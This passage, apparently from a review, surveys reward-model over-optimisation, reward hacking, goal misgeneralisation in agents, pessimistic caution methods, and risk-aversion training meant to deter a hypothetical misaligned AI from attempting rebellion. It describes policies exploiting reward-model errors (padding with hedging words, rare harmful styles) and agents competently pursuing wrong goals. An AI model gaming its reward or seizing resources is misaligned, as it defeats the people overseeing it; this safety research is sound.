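If the responses also differ in quality, some of the rise in the top score is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out how much. Let $X$ be true quality and $Z$ an independent error, both normal with mean zero. A response with score $s$ then has an expected quality of

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

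With both variances equal to 1, a response's expected quality is half its score. The highest-scoring of 1,000 responses has an average score of 4.58 and an average quality of 2.29, while a perfect reward model would select a response with an average quality of 3.24. With errors of this kind, drawing more responses always raises the average quality of the one selected.

### Measurements of over-optimisation

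In practice, true quality often falls when a system searches for high reward-model scores. Over-optimisation means raising the reward model's score while true quality stalls or falls. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Measuring over-optimisation with human judges would take a huge number of comparisons, so Gao and colleagues replaced the judges with a reward model with six billion parameters and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", quality. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of them. They then searched for responses with high proxy scores, using best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning, and measured the gold scores of those responses.

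The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. For best-of-N sampling, the gain in gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty.) With illustrative values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the gain peaks at 1 when $d=2$, which corresponds to about 150 responses, and it is back to zero at $d=4$, or about 24 million responses. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000.

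Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall, with $\log d$ replacing the second $d$ in the formula. It moved much further from the reference policy than best-of-N sampling for the same gain, so equal KL divergences don't mean equal amounts of search across the two methods. Larger proxy reward models and more training data reduced the fall, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Adding a KL penalty worked no better than stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

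Gao and colleagues expect that out-of-distribution errors cause most of the decline. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy would learn that length is good, and the search would then produce answers so long that extra length no longer helps. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't separate it from other explanations. The gold scores also came from a reward model of the same family as the proxies, and they acknowledge that reward models' scores are substantially correlated. Any mistakes the proxy shared with the gold model would have counted as true quality.

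*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) measured how the peak gold score depends on the amount of training data. The experiment used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. It trained the proxies on $M$ comparisons, with $M$ ranging from 600 to 300,000, and drew up to 8,192 responses per prompt. The peak gold score grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which increases by only 40% over that 500-fold range.

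For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation and $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the data hardly distinguish the two. Growth proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt M$ fitted far worse. Aouad and colleagues used the gold scores to find each peak, which a developer doesn't have. They didn't test human preferences or train a policy.

Their theory includes a reward model that reverts perfectly. It assumes that all possible responses have independent, normally distributed rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that a share $p$ of them are relevant to any given prompt. For a policy with KL divergence of at most $K$ from the reference policy, the average gain is then at most

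$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

To show that a policy can come close to this limit, the proof uses a reward model that predicts each response's expected reward given the comparisons, so every response missing from the comparisons gets exactly the average. With this reward model, a policy's expected true reward always equals its expected score, so further search eventually stops helping but never lowers the expected true reward. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured must come from reward models whose scores differ from this expected reward.

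### Rare, large errors

A reward model may instead make a few very large errors. Suppose it scores ordinary responses perfectly, but one response in 1,000 is nonsense with a true quality of −3 and a score of 10. The table compares this with the earlier case of independent normal errors. In both cases, the quality of ordinary responses has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Responses drawn | True quality with normal errors | True quality with rare nonsense |
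|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.49 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | −0.71 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | −3.00 |

The second reward model works better for small searches but fails badly for large ones. A test on 100 random responses would probably include no nonsense, so the reward model would look perfect.

Errors can also have a heavy tail, meaning that very large ones are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose the chance of an error above $z$ is $1/z^2$ for $z$ above 1, whatever the response's quality. Among 10,000 responses, the largest error is then typically around 100, while the best quality is about 3.9. The error almost entirely determines which response scores highest, so that response's expected quality is about 0.03, hardly better than that of a response picked at random.

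A KL penalty gives little protection against such errors. Under this distribution, one response in a million has an error above 1,000. A policy that produces such responses 1% of the time raises its average score by at least 10, yet its KL divergence from the reference policy is only 0.08. With normal errors of standard deviation 1, raising the average error by 10 would require a divergence of 50. The heavy-tailed case is sometimes called "catastrophic Goodhart", because the score can grow without limit while the KL divergence stays near zero and quality does not improve.

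### Low average error with a bad policy

Developers usually judge a reward model by its average error on data like its training data. Lukas, in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, summarises proofs from a paper presented at the ICML 2025 conference that a policy can perform badly even when this average error is low. The paper calls this "error-regret mismatch". Regret is the gap between a policy's true reward and the best possible reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

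The basic result is that if a high-regret policy takes actions that are rare in the training data, there is a reward model with low average error for which that policy is optimal.

For example, suppose true rewards range from 0 to 1, and one harmful style of answer makes up one in 10,000 training examples. A reward model gives this style a score of 1 when its true reward is 0, but scores everything else correctly, and nothing else scores above 0.9. The average error is 0.0001, but an agent that seeks the highest score always gives the harmful answer. Lukas gives the example of a rare style in which the answer to a dangerous request has a cat emoji in place of every space.

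Collecting different data may not remove the problem. Suppose there are 101 harmful styles with no overlap. Their shares of the training data add up to at most 100%, so at least one has a share below 1%. If the developer accepts any reward model with an average error of up to 1% of the reward range, an accepted model could still lead to a harmful policy, whatever the dataset. Lukas argues that chatbots can plausibly meet this condition because so many answer styles exist.

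The proofs also cover training on comparisons with a KL penalty, provided that every prompt has at least one response that is bad and sufficiently unlikely under the reference policy. The formula for the best penalised policy shows why the penalty may not help. If a response has a reference probability of one in a million and $\beta$ is 0.1, a score 1.4 points above all the others is enough for the policy to choose it about half the time.

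If every action has some chance of appearing in the training data, a small enough average error guarantees low regret. But the permitted error shrinks with the probability of the rarest action, and for a language model that probability is tiny.

These are worst-case results, because a dataset counts as unsafe if even one harmful reward model fits it, however unlikely training is to produce that model. A reward model that always reverted to a moderate or low score on rare responses would not be harmful in this way, as long as good ordinary responses scored higher. The conservative reward model that Kang and colleagues built for biographies has a low default. The theorems allow for such models, but they imply that a low average error cannot confirm that a reward model behaves this way on every rare response.

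### Different scores for equally good responses

A search can also exploit errors on ordinary responses. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading reward models on questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". It counted two scores as equal if they differed by no more than 10% of the spread for that question. The reward models ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one in 93% to 99% of pairs, but gave equal scores to equally good answers in only 35% to 45%. The second figure is based on treating all incorrect answers to a question as equally bad, so it may slightly understate how well the reward models perform.

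These small differences matter in reinforcement learning because any departure from the average score shifts the policy. If the differences follow a pattern, the policy can learn to produce that pattern in every response, whereas it can benefit from independent errors only by chance.

Viswanathan and colleagues trained a reward model on comparisons between pairs of responses. In 80% of the pairs, only the preferred response followed the user's instructions correctly. In the other 20%, both responses were equally correct, and the preferred one used more hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". A policy trained on the reward model's scores at first became better at following instructions, then got worse as it filled its answers with hedging words.

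Their remedy groups responses whose scores are probably equal and replaces each score with the rank of its group. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four reward models and two strengths of KL penalty. With the GRM reward model and the weaker penalty, accuracy on a test of following precise instructions fell from 77.5% before training to 43.5% with the original scores and 63.0% with the group ranks. With the stronger penalty, it fell to 66.1% with the original scores and 69.1% with the group ranks. The remedy therefore reduced the damage, but the model still did worse on this test than before training.

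Viswanathan and colleagues report that grouping never made results significantly worse, but in one case average accuracy on a mathematics test dropped from 51.6% to 33.4%. The three runs behind the 33.4% average varied greatly, so one of them may have collapsed.

### Penalising unfamiliar responses

Yu and colleagues use a lower confidence bound to make best-of-N sampling safer. They measure uncertainty by how unfamiliar a response is to the reward model. Their method, which they call caution, works as follows:

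1. Take the features that the reward model computes at an inner layer for each response.
2. Train a second, smaller network to predict those features, using typical responses from the language model.
3. For a new response, measure the squared error of the prediction.
4. Subtract a multiple of that error from the reward model's score and choose the response with the highest result.

The second network has only learned to predict features of typical responses, so its errors should be larger on unusual ones. Reinforcement learning researchers use the same signal, which they call curiosity, to reward an agent for finding new situations, whereas a cautious system subtracts it from the reward.

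Yu and colleagues tested the method on answers by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, scored with a small OpenAssistant reward model. They trained the second network only on answers to school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The other two benchmarks are MATH-500, which contains harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard, which contains mostly other kinds of reasoning. The table shows the share of correct answers, first at the best N between 1 and 512 and then at N = 512.

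| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Typicality alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty greatly reduced over-optimisation on GSM8K. Yu and colleagues say performance there improved steadily with N, although these averages drop slightly from their peak.

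On BigBench-Hard, choosing the most typical response and ignoring the reward model worked best, with a final accuracy of 22.1%. Adding the reward model's scores to the typicality measure lowered this to 11.0%. With the reward model alone, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7% as N increased. Random scores would have kept accuracy the same at every N, so the highest scores must have gone disproportionately to wrong answers. Designers cannot know how large to make the penalty for a new task unless they can tell in advance whether the reward model works on it.

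Penalising atypical responses may have helped partly by favouring correctly formatted answers. The GSM8K prompt specified how to mark the final answer. In one example, the response that the reward model scored highest among 1,000 was long, wrong and in the wrong format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. A short, correct and properly formatted answer to another question rose from 976th place to first. Checking accuracy separately for correctly formatted responses would show how much the method improves the choice of reasoning.

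Two other tests help explain why the method works. When the second network predicted the features of a random network instead of the reward model's, the best final accuracy on GSM8K fell from 81.0% to 74.9%. A more powerful predictor also gave worse results, even though it reproduced the features more accurately. Yu and colleagues suggest that it had also learned to predict the features of unusual responses, which removed the signal.

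The paper also includes a proof for a simplified case in which true reward depends on a few features, and the reward model gets those right but also responds to irrelevant ones. If the irrelevant part of the score varies as much as the true reward, best-of-N sampling gets 71% of the best possible gain, the same share as in the earlier example with normal errors. With a suitable penalty on the irrelevant part, the average shortfall stays below a fixed limit as N grows. Ordinary best-of-N sampling still improves with N in this case, so the theory doesn't account for the falls in the experiments.

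### Shared errors in ensembles

Averaging the scores of several reward models reduces the errors specific to each model, but not the errors they share. Suppose five reward models each have errors of variance 1, half of it from a shared error. The variance of the average is then $0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6$. Among 1,000 equally good responses, the top average score is inflated by 2.51, compared with 3.24 for a single model and 1.45 for five models with fully independent errors. With an unlimited number of models, the inflation would still be 2.29.

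Penalising disagreement between reward models doesn't remove the errors they share, because the models agree on those errors. Shared errors are likely because reward models often learn from similar data. For example, the reward models in Verhoeven and colleagues' memorisation study tended to favour longer responses.

Yu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues, which found that ensembles reduce reward hacking, the exploitation of a reward model's flaws, but don't eliminate it. This would happen if the models in an ensemble shared some of their errors. Viswanathan and colleagues tried averaging four scores from the same reward model, with a random 2% of its units switched off each time. The average was no better than a single score at treating equally good answers as equal. But the four versions had the same weights and would share most of their errors, so the test provides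 little evidence about reward models trained separately.

### Conservative training before online training

*Pessimism's Paradox* reports that caution early in training can make over-optimisation worse later. The experiment first trained three copies of the language model Qwen3-14B on recorded comparisons with direct preference optimisation. The weight $\beta$, which keeps the policy close to its reference, was 0.31, 1.00 or 2.38. Each copy then trained online, writing new answers to GSM8K problems and learning from the average score of three smaller reward models.

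The paper measures damage by the "Goodhart gap", which is the reward models' average score minus the true accuracy, after dividing each by its starting value. The positive gaps over the whole run added up to 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8 for the three values of $\beta$, with the largest total after the most conservative training.

The proposed explanation is that conservative training makes the policy's answers less varied and concentrates them in a narrow region of the reward models' training distribution. The reward models would disagree more about answers in that region, and online training would exploit the disagreement.

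The evidence for this chain is thin. The paper, from an ICML 2026 workshop, reports perfect rank correlations between $\beta$ and the damage, but each correlation uses only three settings, and the paper reports no repeated runs. Three unrelated numbers will be in increasing order one time in six, so the claimed significance level of below 5% cannot be right.

Several of the paper's measurements also fit the explanation poorly. The three policies' answers were almost equally varied, with entropies of 0.81 to 0.82. The paper claims to prove that entropy falls as $\beta$ rises, but the derivation in its appendix gives the opposite result. The reward models did disagree more at higher $\beta$, with an average standard deviation of 2.09 compared with 1.80, even though the answers were slightly closer to their training data.

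The damage measure may be unreliable. The Goodhart gap was negative for most of training, meaning accuracy had risen more, relative to its starting value, than the reward models' score had. In the run with the lowest $\beta$, the gap reached about −3 million. This could happen if the first batch contained no correct answers, because the formula would then divide by a number close to zero. Since the damage measure ignores negative gaps, this would make the least conservative policy look safer than it was.

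The experiment also used $\beta$ to set both the conservatism of the earlier stage and the strength of a penalty during online training, so either could have caused the differences. For future benchmarks, the paper's appendix recommends at least three runs per setting and at least five to eight values of $\beta$ to check the shape of the relationship.

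## Experiments on agents in unfamiliar environments

In a task with many steps, an agent's behaviour can show how competent it is and what goal it is pursuing, as well as whether it prefers a safe answer. Suppose a delivery robot that has only worked in one office starts in another. If it stops and asks for help, it is cautious. If it drives into walls, it is incompetent. If it steers skilfully around every desk to the corner where the post room was in the old office, it is competently pursuing the wrong goal.

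### Goal misgeneralisation

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) say that goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to pursue a different goal. They consider this potentially more dangerous than incompetence, which can cause accidents, because a capable agent can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes.

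Their main experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns any. The training levels all differed, but the coin was always at the right end. In the test levels, the researchers put the coin in a random reachable place. The agent still dealt with the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

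An agent that ignores the coin will still often touch it by accident, because the coin may lie on its path. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on solving the problem, a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the standard agent may have done better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. Langosco and colleagues similarly calculated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Their agent missed the real coin somewhat less often, so it may not have ignored the coin entirely.

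More varied training largely fixed the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that agents improved greatly when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere. In *CoinRun*, the agent using the paper's new method kept learning in the test levels without seeing rewards there, and it went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck.

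Langosco and colleagues found the same kind of failure in other games:

- An agent learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, it still went to the corner.
- Another agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials.
- A third agent earned rewards for opening chests with keys, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

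The CoinRun agent also included a network called a critic, which predicts future reward. In the unfamiliar levels, the critic's predictions across 950 images were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. If the predictions had reverted to an average, they would have been similar everywhere. The test levels still contained the walls and obstacles that the critic had learned to respond to, and only their relation to the reward had changed. There was therefore little reason for these features to weaken as they do in the proposed mechanism for reversion.

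When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent passed through it and kept going right in all 114 trials where it reached the wall, even though the critic's predictions were highest just before the wall. The policy had therefore learned a goal of its own rather than simply following the critic, so correct reward predictions would not have guaranteed correct behaviour.

Langosco and colleagues tested whether agents in a small grid were competently pursuing the wrong goal or were simply incompetent. They compared the probability that an agent was heading for a particular square with the probability that it was following a rule without any goal. The probability that it was heading for a particular square was above 99.9% for an agent that went to the goal's old position, and about 7% for an agent that had memorised one route and moved randomly elsewhere. This test would not reliably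 identify caution, because an agent that deliberately stayed where it was could look like one whose goal was that square.

### Losing the goal but keeping the skills

*Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution* is a question on the Alignment Forum about whether agents could fail this way in general. It starts from Paul Christiano's argument that a model trained by gradient descent can behave intelligently only by using parts that were active on the training distribution. From this, the questioner conjectures that if an agent trained with a suitable loss is too far out of distribution to pursue the intended goal, it won't act intelligently either, so the worst result would be incompetence. A soldier agent that defects to another army and still fights well would be a counterexample.

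One reply is that the same parts are at work in the new environment but need not still serve the original goal. CoinRun supports this reply. Jumping over obstacles and moving right were both useful throughout training, and the agent kept doing both when the coin was moved. Another reply is that an agent's goal and its skills may depend on different regularities in the world, and the ones behind the goal may fail first. In CoinRun, the coin was no longer at the end of the level, but lava was still deadly.

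The discussion also includes a proposal to add caution by design. A robot would pass each camera image through an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, and would shut down if the reconstruction was poor. For example, a factory robot that opened an emergency exit would stop because the autoencoder could not compress the view of daylight and open sky well.

Another participant objects that a new machine on the factory floor might look ordinary enough to pass the check but still lead the robot to act wrongly. The same could happen in CoinRun, since a level with a moved coin contains only familiar parts. Another suggestion is to shut the robot down when its predictions of what it will see next become unusually inaccurate. This probably wouldn't help in CoinRun either, because the character, enemies and obstacles behave as before.

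### Learning to be cautious

In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) tried to make an agent cautious without telling it which situations were dangerous or which actions were safe. In their first task, which resembles the photograph game, the agent sees a handwritten digit and either names it or asks for help. A correct answer earns +1, a wrong answer earns 0, and asking for help always earns +0.25. After training on 60,000 digits, the agent saw pictures of clothing and letters.

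An agent that used a single reward network and picked the action with the highest predicted reward asked for help on fewer than 2% of the clothing pictures. If its predictions had fully reverted to the OCS, it would have asked every time, because the OCS for naming a digit is only 0.1. But a prediction that starts at 1 must move 83% of the way to 0.1 before it falls below 0.25, the point at which the agent asks for help. In the photograph game, where a mistake loses 4 points, a move of about 20% was enough. The result therefore doesn't rule out partial reversion, but it shows that partial reversion would not make this agent cautious.

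To build the cautious agents, Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained 2,000 reward networks with different starting weights and differently shuffled data. Their algorithm repeatedly draws $N$ of these networks and adjusts the policy to increase its reward under the $k$ networks that give it the lowest reward. The most cautious version, 1-of-20, draws 20 networks and uses only the one that gives the lowest reward. All the networks learned to predict a reward of 0.25 for asking for help, but their predictions for naming a digit differed when the image showed a shoe.

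The table shows how often the agents asked for help. The algorithm can choose a policy for the whole collection of pictures or for one picture at a time.

| Pictures | Single network | 1-of-20, whole collection | 1-of-20, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | under 2% | 29% | 89% |
| Letters | about 1% | 6% | 68% |
| New digits | almost never | almost never | 2% |

The agent is more cautious when the algorithm handles one picture at a time, because the algorithm can then use the network that is most pessimistic about that picture. A network that is pessimistic about the whole collection may still be optimistic about a particular shoe. When the most cautious agent labelled a letter as a digit, it was usually a letter that looks like one, such as "o" or "s".

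The agents also needed enough data to learn that help was reliable. In a version with slightly noisy rewards, agents trained on only 1% of the digits did not become more cautious as the algorithm became more pessimistic, because the networks had not seen enough examples to agree on the reward for asking. Pessimistic agents trained on 10% of the digits asked for help even more readily than those trained on all of them.

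Another task separates pessimism from reversion more clearly. It has no help action, and naming digit $a$ earns $a+1$ if correct and $-(a+2)/9$ if wrong. For a random guess, the average reward is

$$0.1(a+1) - 0.9\cdot\frac{a+2}{9} = -0.1$$

whichever digit the agent names. Naming 9 can win 10 points or lose 1.22, while naming 0 can win 1 point or lose 0.22. Full reversion would give every action the same predicted reward and no reason to prefer low digits. The most pessimistic agents nevertheless chose lower digits for clothing than the other agents did, so their caution must have come from differences between the networks' predictions.

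Mohammedalamen and colleagues also built a simple driving game. The reward is +1 for each space the car moves forward, −2 for each space in a ditch, and minus twice the car's speed for hitting an obstacle. During training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches beside the road, but in the test they could also appear on the road. Agents without the pessimistic rule almost always drove at full speed. The more pessimistic agents drove more slowly, hit fewer obstacles and hit them at lower speeds. Some of the reward networks had generalised the penalty for collisions in the ditch to collisions on the road, and the pessimistic rule gave those networks more influence.

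The algorithm assumes that the agent knows how its actions change the environment. In the paper's opening example, snow changes both how a road looks and how well the tyres grip. The method covers uncertainty about rewards, but not about whether the car will skid.

### Rewards that the agent cannot see

An agent may also have to act without seeing its rewards. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) study this in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, using a simulated robot that waters plants on a 10 × 10 grid. The robot earns +1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for watering a wet one and −0.2 for spilling water on the floor, but it sees these rewards only when something monitors it.

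In the first environment, the robot could use monitoring at a penalty of 0.2 per step. A baseline that counted every unseen reward as zero learned to use monitoring on every step. Another, which discarded all steps with unseen rewards, learned to use it whenever it watered. An agent that filled in the missing rewards with a learned reward model soon stopped using monitoring and came close to the best possible performance.

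In the next environment, only the left half of a room was monitored, so the reward model learned from that half alone. The robot still watered plants about equally well in both halves. Mohammedalamen and Bowling measured generalisation by dividing the model's average squared error on unseen rewards by its error on seen ones. The ratio was 1.004, so the predictions were almost equally accurate in both halves.

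They then added four cacti to the unmonitored half. Watering a cactus costs 1 point, but the robot never saw this penalty. It watered the cacti about as often as the ordinary plants, although they looked different in its input. The error ratio rose above two billion, mainly because the model had learned the rewards it could see so precisely. If it predicted +1 for watering a cactus, the squared error would be 4, and a ratio of two billion would imply an average squared error of about two billionths on the seen rewards. The robot remained competent, but it did active harm because its reward model had extrapolated wrongly.

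To test a remedy, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models and used the same pessimistic algorithm as in the earlier work. The monitored half contained both plants and cacti, and the unmonitored half also contained new kinds of plant. With a single reward model, the robot watered ordinary plants in the unmonitored half 4.1 times per episode and one new kind 4.0 times. With the 1-of-10 policy, it watered the ordinary plants about 4.8 times and the new kind about 0.8 times, so the policy was selectively cautious rather than simply less active.

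The new kinds of plant also show why novelty alone doesn't determine what a reward model predicts. The input described each kind with three numbers: (1, 1, 0) for ordinary plants and (0, 1, 1) for cacti. The new kind that the robot watered so often was (1, 0, 0), which has the leading 1 that only ordinary plants had and lacks the final 1 that only cacti had. Mohammedalamen and Bowling suggest that it looked like a "super-plant". The robot never watered (0, 0, 1) or (1, 0, 1), both of which have that final 1.

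Much of the improvement may have come from using many models instead of one, rather than from pessimism. The less pessimistic 5-of-10 policy reduced watering of the (1, 0, 0) plant almost as much as the 1-of-10 policy did. A policy based on the average of the ensemble would test this explanation.

### Safe behaviour from wrong rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that pessimism can produce good behaviour even when the rewards are wrong. They trained about 16,000 agents on recorded data. In some runs they replaced every reward with zero, in others with a random number between 0 and 1, and in others with the negative of the true reward.

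Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, is meant to move forward as fast as possible without falling. Agents trained on wrong rewards with a pessimistic algorithm called ATAC often moved better than the policy that had collected the data, and often better than agents trained by behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded actions. In a few cases they did better than agents trained on the true reward. They also stayed upright for longer, although none of the wrong rewards encouraged this.

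Li and colleagues attribute the result to pessimism combined with a pattern in the data. A pessimistic agent treats situations missing from the data as very bad, so it tries to stay in familiar ones for as long as possible, a tendency they call the survival instinct. In Hopper, an episode ends when the robot falls, so the longest recordings come from robots that moved well. An agent that tries to stay within the data therefore learns to stay upright.

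A constant negative reward can make a walking robot fall to end its episode, but pessimism about unfamiliar situations can keep it upright. Suppose every familiar step earns −0.5, the agent assumes −1 for each step in an unknown situation, and the discount factor is 0.99. Staying in familiar situations forever is worth −50. Falling after 100 steps and entering an unknown situation from then on is worth about −68, so the agent prefers to stay upright. For Hopper and Walker, Li and colleagues removed the recorded final steps when they trained agents on wrong rewards, so the data did not show falling as a way to end the episode.

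Both conditions are necessary. Data from HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, lack the useful pattern because every episode lasts 1,000 steps, however well the robot runs. In most cases, agents trained on these data with wrong rewards did no better than the recorded behaviour or behaviour cloning. Some Hopper and Walker datasets combine recordings from many policies, which gives an agent many ways to stay within the data. On these datasets, agents generally did worse with wrong rewards than with true ones. More varied data can therefore make an agent more dependent on correct rewards.

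Pessimistic algorithms also differ in how well they tolerate wrong rewards. Conservative Q-learning almost completely failed with wrong rewards on the Walker datasets, except on expert data, which was recorded from near-optimal policies. On expert data, all five algorithms reached expert level on Walker and HalfCheetah even with wrong rewards, because an agent that stays within such data behaves like an expert.

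The effect also appeared when the goals changed. Li and colleagues trained simulated robot arms on 15 tasks and tested each on 50 new goals. Two strongly pessimistic algorithms generally matched or beat behaviour cloning despite wrong rewards. In these data, failed attempts stopped after 500 steps, but successful ones carried a signal that led the algorithms to treat them as unlimited in length.

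Li and colleagues warn that the pattern in the data may also conflict with what the user wants. If the longest recordings of a cleaning robot show it spinning in a corner, a pessimistic agent could learn to spin. Their guarantee, like the others for pessimistic agents, assumes that the environment has not changed.

### Cars that stop and stay stopped

Staying close to familiar behaviour can also leave an agent doing nothing. Codevilla and colleagues reported in 2019 that driving agents trained to imitate people sometimes stop and then stay stopped.

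A network can learn this habit from ordinary driving data. If a camera records ten images a second and a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light, about 300 images show a stationary car. In all but the last, the right action is to remain still. A network that learns "if the speed is zero, don't accelerate" is correct on 99.7% of these images, but a car it controls will never start moving again once it stops.

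Such a network stops the car without comparing the risk of moving with the risk of staying, although stopping may look cautious. It would keep the car still even in the middle of a junction or with a lorry approaching from behind, so its behaviour is not reliably safe. It is also not useful, because the car doesn't reach its destination.

### Risk aversion at very high stakes

Developers can also train agents to dislike risk in general and check whether this carries over to situations they could not safely use for training. For example, an AI agent with goals its developers did not intend might have to choose between cooperating with people for a modest payment and attempting a rebellion that is less likely to succeed but would bring enormous resources. A sufficiently risk-averse agent would cooperate. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor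 and colleagues, 2026) introduced RiskAverseOOD, a test of whether risk aversion learned from small gambles extends to astronomically large ones.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* describes training the language model Qwen3-8B on low-stakes choices and testing it on questions with astronomical stakes. Before training, the model chose the safe option in 2% of these questions. This rose to about 70% after supervised training on risk-averse answers, 52% after direct preference optimisation and 39% with activation steering, which changes the network's internal activations while it runs. The paper's abstract on the ICML conference website gives somewhat different figures, with 65% for supervised training and 46% for direct preference optimisation, and reports that activation steering performed poorly on Qwen.

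Zhang and colleagues also trained a reward model, which scored risk-averse reasoning above risk-neutral or excessively risk-averse reasoning in 99.6% of pairs. Recognising the better of two arguments was therefore much easier than consistently choosing the safe option. The researchers conclude that the trained models are not yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe.

The target behaviour comes from a formula for the value of money, $u(x) = -e^{-0.01x}$, where $x$ is in dollars. Under this formula, a 50% chance of $100 is worth the same as a certain $38. The value levels off quickly, so all gains above $1,000 are worth almost the same. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey et al., 2026) prints one of the benchmark's questions. One option has an 86% chance of winning $28,000 and a 14% chance of losing $70,000. The other has a 78% chance of winning $890,000 and a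 22% chance of losing $70,000. The formula favours the first option because it has the smaller chance of a loss. A model could therefore answer correctly by always choosing the lower chance of loss, without having learned how much risk is acceptable.

Dhoot and colleagues tested whether the training still worked when the format of the questions changed. They gave four newer Qwen and Gemma models a written description of a risk-averse character and trained them to behave as if that description were always in their prompt. For comparison, they trained other copies with the earlier methods. Some tests replaced numerical probabilities with words such as "likely", and others required the model to act through a software tool or divide a budget freely.

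On these tests, the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46% to 57% for the earlier methods. The earlier methods did as well or better on the Gemma models. The researchers had trained twelve versions of each model, so reporting the best one probably makes the method look more reliable than it is. When they removed the list of options, models trained with the earlier methods often reused the answer format from training and put the whole budget into the gamble. One of the Gemma models was instead too cautious on every question that tested the exact degree of risk aversion.

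All of these choices are hypothetical. The model is asked to imagine that it is an artificial agent with its own bank account, and no money changes hands. Such questions can test whether a model's answers stay consistent as the stakes and wording change. If a model chooses the risky option in a harmless question, developers also have good reason not to rely on its caution elsewhere. But a correct answer may only show that the model has learned what a risk-averse agent would say, and having it use a tool in the test does not make the consequences real. Developers could give an agent a small budget of real computing time and see whether it takes the same gambles, although this would still test only low stakes.

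## Observations of released language models, AI agents and driverless cars

Released AI systems work with real users, software and traffic, so their behaviour shows whether caution appears outside experiments and whether it helps. It rarely reveals the cause, because most developers keep their training data secret and add filters, approval prompts and hidden instructions. If a chatbot declines a strange question, the reward model used in its training may have reverted to a value that favoured declining. Alternatively, the developer may have trained the chatbot on examples of "I don't know", or a filter may have blocked an answer. A user could see much the same reply in each case.

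### Questions that nobody can answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. In one example, a dog owner asks how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't state the dog's weight. Other questions had a false premise, or asked about matters of opinion or events after the model's training. The researchers made unanswerable mathematics and science questions by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary problems. A problem about Ana's apples might then consist only of "How many apples does she have left?"

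A response counted as an abstention if it avoided a direct answer, such as by admitting ignorance or pointing out what was missing. A small language model judged the responses and was right on 88% of a sample that people checked.

The models abstained almost always on one set of questions with no known answer, but hardly ever on the medical dataset MediQ. Model size made almost no difference, with Llama 3.1 models of 8 billion and 405 billion parameters having nearly the same average.

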